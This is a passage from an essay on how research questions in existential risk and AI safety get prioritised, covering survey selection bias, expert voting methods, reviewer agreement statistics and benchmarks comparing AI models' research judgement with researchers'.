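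Asking the people who build a technology about its risks also introduces bias. Engineers who expect AI to kill everyone are less likely to take jobs building it, so those who do will tend to give low estimates. Many may have no estimate at all. A participant in *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks that most machine-learning researchers don't have a probability of AI catastrophe in mind, and that many dismiss the idea because they see too little evidence for it. People who study existential risk are probably more often comfortable putting numbers on speculative events.

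If surveyors knew how likely each kind of person was to join the field, they could correct the average exactly. In the example, each specialist who says 1% stands for 100 scientists, each who says 10% stands for five, and each who says 50% stands for 1.25. Weighting their answers by those numbers brings the average back to 2.3%. Nobody knows these rates, but surveyors could ask specialists what they believed before entering the field, and ask them to rate only dangers outside their own subject.

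Neither remedy would separate the effects of selection from those of learning. Specialists may give high estimates because they have studied the evidence and the evidence is alarming, in which case correcting their average downwards would be a mistake. A funder could test this by paying randomly chosen scientists to study the danger for several months. If their average estimate stayed near 2%, selection would explain most of the gap. If it rose towards 17%, the specialists probably know something other people don't.

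The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 debate on AI came fairly close to this. The sceptics studied the subject for weeks, and their median estimate barely moved. But the institute had recruited them because they were sceptical, so neither they nor the worried experts on the other side were a random sample.

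## How reliably people and AI models judge which questions matter

The early existential risk groups chose their questions mostly through discussion among a few people who knew one another. In other fields, researchers have asked larger groups to make such choices under fixed rules and measured how often experts agree. Their results suggest how much to trust a small group's judgement.

### Choosing questions by vote

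In 2005 the Cambridge ecologist Bill Sutherland set out to find the 100 ecological questions of most interest to policymakers. Future Earth's *Any questions?* (2014) describes how a few dozen people worked through more than 1,000 candidate questions in rounds of voting and discussion. Only the policymakers at the meeting could vote. Other organisers have since used the procedure for agriculture, plant science, forestry and several other subjects.

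Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2011), in *Methods for collaboratively identifying research priorities and emerging issues in science*, set out the method in general form:

1. The organisers recruit people from different backgrounds, who consult their colleagues and submit questions.
2. The organisers sort the questions by theme, and the participants score them privately, without seeing anyone else's scores.
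3. At a workshop, small groups discuss each theme. They merge duplicates, reword vague questions and drop weak ones.
4. The participants vote on what remains.

The private scoring comes first because people who have heard a respected colleague's opinion tend to move towards it. The discussion then gives someone with unusual knowledge a chance to change the others' minds.

The method also has rules for what counts as an acceptable question:

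- A realistic research design could answer it.
- Its answer is a matter of fact and doesn't depend on value judgements.
- It addresses an important gap in knowledge.
- A research team could cover its scope in space and time.
- It is more specific than a general topic.
- "It all depends" would not be an adequate answer, and usually neither would yes or no.
- If it concerns an intervention, it names the subject, the intervention and a measurable outcome.

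Phoenix's question of how small a mechanical part can be before thermal noise makes it useless would easily satisfy the rules. "Nanotechnology policy" would fail because it is a topic. Why exactly extinction would be bad would also fail as a question, because the answer depends on values. Yet that answer affects how existential risks rank against other problems. The rules favour answerable questions and exclude some of the most basic ones the early researchers faced.

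*80 questions for UK biological security* (Kemp, Aldridge and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to a subject much closer to existential risk. Luke Kemp, who led the work at Cambridge, is also one of the critics who wanted more people to help decide which risks to take. A group of 41 experts from universities, industry and government consulted 168 others and proposed 450 questions. After a vote, 35 participants spent a day refining the list and cutting it to 80. The final questions fell into six categories, including bioengineering, disease threats, invasive species and the misuse of biological materials. One concern was that made-to-order DNA could help somebody build a dangerous virus.

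Over 200 people contributed to the list, so one group of friends could not easily have filled it with their favourite subjects. But like CRN's list of thirty studies, it is too long for a small funder to cover.

Voting can also remove a question whose importance only a few people understand. Suppose 35 people score questions from 1 to 10. Three specialists give one question a 10 because they know something the others don't, and the other 32 give it a 2. Its average is 2.7, so it ranks below a question that everyone scores 5. Organisers could protect such questions by reserving a few places for those with a small number of very high scores, although some would turn out to be pet topics.

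### Ordering questions by what depends on them

In 2020 Convergence Analysis, a small research group working on existential risk strategy, arranged its questions as a tree, which shows which answers depend on others in a way a flat list doesn't. Michael Aird compiled the questions under the title *Crucial questions for longtermists*. One broad question is how valuable it is to reduce existential risk. A question beneath it is how good the future might be if no existential catastrophe occurs, and a question beneath that is how large a future humanity could have.

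To judge whether a narrow question matters, a researcher can check whether its answer would change the answer to the broader question above it, then repeat the check at each level. For example, whether a tip can place carbon atoms reliably might affect whether nanofactories are possible, which might affect how much a funder should spend on their dangers. If the funder has already ruled out nanotechnology for other reasons, the chemistry no longer affects the decision. A panel of chemists might still vote for the first question because they find it interesting.

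The tree has no probabilities, so unlike the Forecasting Research Institute's conditional trees, it can't show how much answering a question would change anyone's estimate. Some questions also belong on several branches. For example, when AGI arrives affects how soon safety research must finish, whether emulation could come first, and when donors should spend their money. Like FHI's early agenda, the tree depended on the judgement of a small group, in this case a few people at one organisation who decided which questions to include and where to put them.

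### Scoring research areas

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 specialists from universities, industry and civil society to rate areas of research on the reliability and security of AI, from a list of 105. Respondents scored areas from 1 to 5 for importance (how likely the research was to reduce harm from AI significantly) and for tractability (whether $10 million could produce significant progress). O'Brien and colleagues encouraged them to rate only the areas in which they had expertise.

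These definitions are more precise than FHI's three conditions, but they overlap. Research that makes no progress can hardly reduce harm, so a respondent may count tractability in both scores. Neglect is not scored separately, though the question about $10 million partly captures it, because that sum makes more difference in a small field.

Anyone who ranks areas by two such scores also has to decide how to combine them. Suppose one area scores 5 for importance and 2 for tractability, while another scores 3.4 for both. Adding the scores puts the first ahead, by 7 to 6.8, but multiplying them puts the second ahead, by 11.6 to 10. The right method depends on what a point means. If each extra point stands for ten times as much, adding the scores corresponds to multiplying the real quantities, as Cotton-Barratt's formula requires. If scores are proportional to the real quantities, multiplying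 the scores is correct. But then the most important area could be at most five times as important as the least important, whereas Ord found differences of a hundredfold or more between health programmes.

People know their own subjects well, but they tend to choose subjects they already consider important. Different people also rated different areas, so an area could rank high because its raters were generous. If each respondent rated 20 areas, for example, an average area would have about ten ratings. Whether ten is enough depends on how closely experts agree.

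### How often expert reviewers agree

Agencies that fund research have long asked several experts to judge the same proposal. In 2018 Elizabeth Pier and colleagues published an experiment that imitated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health. They had 43 reviewers assess 25 real applications and found no agreement about the applications' quality. Reviewers also differed in how they converted strengths and weaknesses into a score. An application's result seemed to depend more on its reviewers than on its content.

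All 25 applications had eventually won funding, so the reviewers were comparing good proposals with each other. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, a 2016 study, found that pairs of reviewers agreed 81–82% of the time on whether weaker applications deserved funding, but only 33–35% of the time on the top-scoring ones. Pairs with more expertise did no better than pairs with less. If the same is true of questions about existential risk, a group should be fairly good at rejecting poor questions and much worse at choosing the best of those that remain.

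Agreement is higher in some other programmes, though still modest. The intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement, is 1 when all reviewers of each proposal give it the same score and near 0 when one reviewer's score doesn't help predict another's. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* reports values between 0.18 and 0.37 for nine programmes at the US National Science Foundation, and between 0.38 and 0.55 for six research areas at the Austrian Science Fund.

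Averaging over more people helps. If a single reviewer's scores have a reliability of *r*, the average of *k* independent reviewers has a reliability of

*kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

When *r* is 0.2, the average of ten reviewers' ratings has a reliability of 0.71, compared with 0.43 for the average of three. A survey with ten ratings for each area could produce a reasonably stable ranking even if individual experts disagreed a good deal. With three ratings, more than half of the variation in the averages would come from who happened to answer.

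Choosing reviewers more carefully seems to help less. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and examined factors such as the reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to one another. Several of these had a statistically detectable relationship with agreement, but most of the effects were small. A funder also shouldn't want perfect agreement. *Registered report protocol*, a 2025 paper on the same subject, points out that reviewers bring different knowledge to a proposal, and that some disagreement is a sign that they are using it.

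It is harder to find out whether reviewers are right. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes a study of 130,000 NIH grants, in which grants with review scores one standard deviation worse than the average went on to have 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer follow-up patents. But other researchers reanalysed the data and found that only the top 2% of scores had much predictive value. Among grants in the top 20%, the scores were barely better than a coin toss at predicting which would do well. The usual cutoff for funding falls between the top 10% and 20%, so reviewers had little success at predicting results near the cutoff, where their decisions mattered most.

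Fame may explain even the success in the top 2%, because famous scientists tend to get better scores and more citations whatever the quality of the project. Citations are also a poor measure of significance for existential risk research, because an answer that helps one government avoid a disaster may interest few academics.

### Testing AI models against researchers

Researchers have begun to test whether AI models can judge which questions matter. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals for AI safety research. Ten safety researchers, with between six months' and four years' experience, scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then selected 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher than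 the other proposal. They treated that researcher's preference as the right answer for the pair.

The best of the 19 models, Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, and other researchers matched them an estimated 77%. For this estimate, Baig and colleagues picked two people who hadn't discussed the proposals with the labeller, then compared one person's score for one proposal with the second person's score for the other. A more usual comparison, in which one other person scored both proposals, gave 83% but was possible for only 50 of the pairs.

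With only 92 pairs, luck has a large effect. Someone who tossed a coin for each pair would score between about 40% and 60% 95% of the time. If 19 people did this independently, the best score would reach about 60% between a third and a half of the time. But there are signs that Fable 5 wasn't guessing. Baig and colleagues found that its score rose from 48% to 60% as they let it reason for longer, and they saw a similar rise when it rated proposals one at a time.

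Fable 5 also did much better on some pairs than others. Each proposal was written in response to a prompt, such as a question about what research would help a team anticipate attacks it hasn't tested for. Claude Opus 4.6 derived these questions from human researchers' proposals, and Baig and colleagues added some of their own. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals came from different prompts, so its overall score implies that it did worse than chance on the 18 pairs that shared a prompt. Models tended to favour whichever proposal answered the prompt more directly, despite instructions not to concentrate on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the prompt, models improved by 17 percentage points on those 18 pairs.

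The other 18 models scored close enough to 50% that luck could explain their results. The lowest-scoring model matched about 41% of the labels. If a model scored that low on a much larger set, it would be detecting what the researchers valued and choosing the opposite, so a user could match the researchers more often by reversing its choices.

Models do much better when someone else has chosen the problem. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models fixed problems in AI research and measured how well they designed experiments and drew conclusions from the results. The best model, Opus 5.5, used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human experts, at about a thirtieth of the cost. In a study Anthropic published in August 2026, AI agents looked for ways to reduce specific failures in AI models, such as deception, and their best method beat ideas from experienced researchers. The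 agents had a score to improve and could find out quickly whether an idea worked.

The same contrast between choosing a question and answering it appears in political science. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI models' research ideas with published work by a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. The evidence on choosing questions is weaker, because it depends on somebody's opinion of what a good question is.

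### What agreement with experts can show

In *TASTE*, researchers recorded which proposal they preferred after spending roughly ten minutes on each, six minutes alone and four in discussion. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which was more useful. The overall score also covered the proposed approach and the quality of the proposal as a whole, so a researcher could prefer a well-planned study of a minor problem to a vague study of a serious one.

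Before any discussion, one researcher's preferences matched another's only 53% of the time. Talking to a colleague didn't raise overall agreement with people outside the conversation, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement rose from 59% to 68% among researchers who said they were strongly confident, but fell among the others. The samples were small, but the pattern matters for Sutherland's method, which also relies on discussion. Workshop organisers might get better results by recording how confident people are in their votes and giving less weight to the less confident ones.

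Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used AI to help sort the causes of disagreement. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Those mistakes are easy to correct. In 23% of cases, the researchers disagreed on factual questions that experiments might eventually settle, such as how well a technique would work on future AI systems. In 21%, they gave different weights to importance, tractability and novelty, or combined them differently. More evidence about AI wouldn't necessarily resolve that disagreement, because two people could accept every number in a proposal and still disagree about whether a small chance of preventing a disaster is worth more than a likely minor improvement.

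A simple model shows how agreement relates to accuracy. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher independently picks it with probability *a*. Two researchers agree if they are both right or both wrong, so they agree with probability

*a*² + (1 − *a*)².

If two researchers agree 77% of the time after discussion and their errors are independent, each could be right about 87% of the time. A model that always picked the better proposal would then match the researchers' labels only about 87% of the time, and a model that scored higher would have to be copying some of their mistakes. Under the same assumption, the 53% agreement before discussion could mean that each researcher was right about 62% of the time, which is weak for one person but useful when combined across a large group.

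However, the equation has a second solution, in which each researcher is right only 13% of the time and they still agree 77% of the time. We can't tell from agreement alone whether people are usually right or usually wrong for the same reason. For TASTE, the second possibility is unlikely, because experienced researchers presumably know something about which experiments work. It is harder to dismiss when nobody has any feedback, as when the participants in FHI's 2008 conference estimated the danger from nanotechnology weapons.

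Some benchmarks compare models' judgements with what researchers later do, rather than with opinions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the researchers' broad directions but fell far behind on specific approaches. *TastyBench* tested whether models could predict how quickly a paper would gather citations. They were quite bad at it, though the paper suggests that citation speed may be a flawed measure of good judgement.

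A model scores well on both measures if it predicts what other researchers will find interesting. A model asked in 2005 to propose work on existential risk would have scored badly for suggesting superintelligence, since hardly anyone published on it in 2006. The measures are therefore least useful for judging neglected questions, which were the ones FHI wanted.

A better test would follow questions long enough to see whether the answers changed any decisions. Sutherland's first list is more than twenty years old, so someone could check which of its 100 questions led to new policies and compare them with rejected candidates. That comparison would be imperfect, since funders may have paid for work on the chosen questions because they were on the list, an advantage the rejected questions never had.

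### More hypotheses than anyone can test

Good judgement about which questions matter becomes more valuable as ideas become easier to generate. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average and that they put most of that time back into research. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. AI had sped up some stages of research, particularly computational work, but experiments and checking still took time.

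A scientist with a long backlog of ideas can test only a few of them. Suppose the ideas' true values follow a bell curve, and the scientist tests the one that a judge scores highest. If the judge's scores have a correlation of *ρ* with the true values, the chosen idea will on average be *ρm* standard deviations better than a typical idea, where *m* is the number of standard deviations by which the best idea is expected to exceed the average. The value of *m* is 1.54 for 10 ideas, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

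| Number of ideas | Weak judge (*ρ* = 0.2) | Fair judge (*ρ* = 0.4) | Good judge (*ρ* = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.65 | 1.30 | 2.59 |

A good judge with 10 hypotheses does almost as well as a fair judge with 1,000, and much better than a weak judge with 1,000. An AI system that produces a hundred times as many hypotheses may therefore help less than a person or system that is better at choosing among them. The extra hypotheses add nothing if the judge cannot tell better ones from worse ones (*ρ* = 0).

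The scientists in the survey also reported a tilt towards safer questions. Codreanu and colleagues mention that other researchers worry models trained on existing literature will steer people towards well-known approaches. In Currie's terms, this would make their searches colder.

Many scientists already ask AI for help choosing what to study. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. When exploring new directions, the scientists often asked it to propose what to investigate. Once they had a more specific question, they usually supplied the idea and asked for help refining or evaluating it. If scientists who consult the same model get similar suggestions, a panel of them voting on research priorities will have fewer independent opinions than members.
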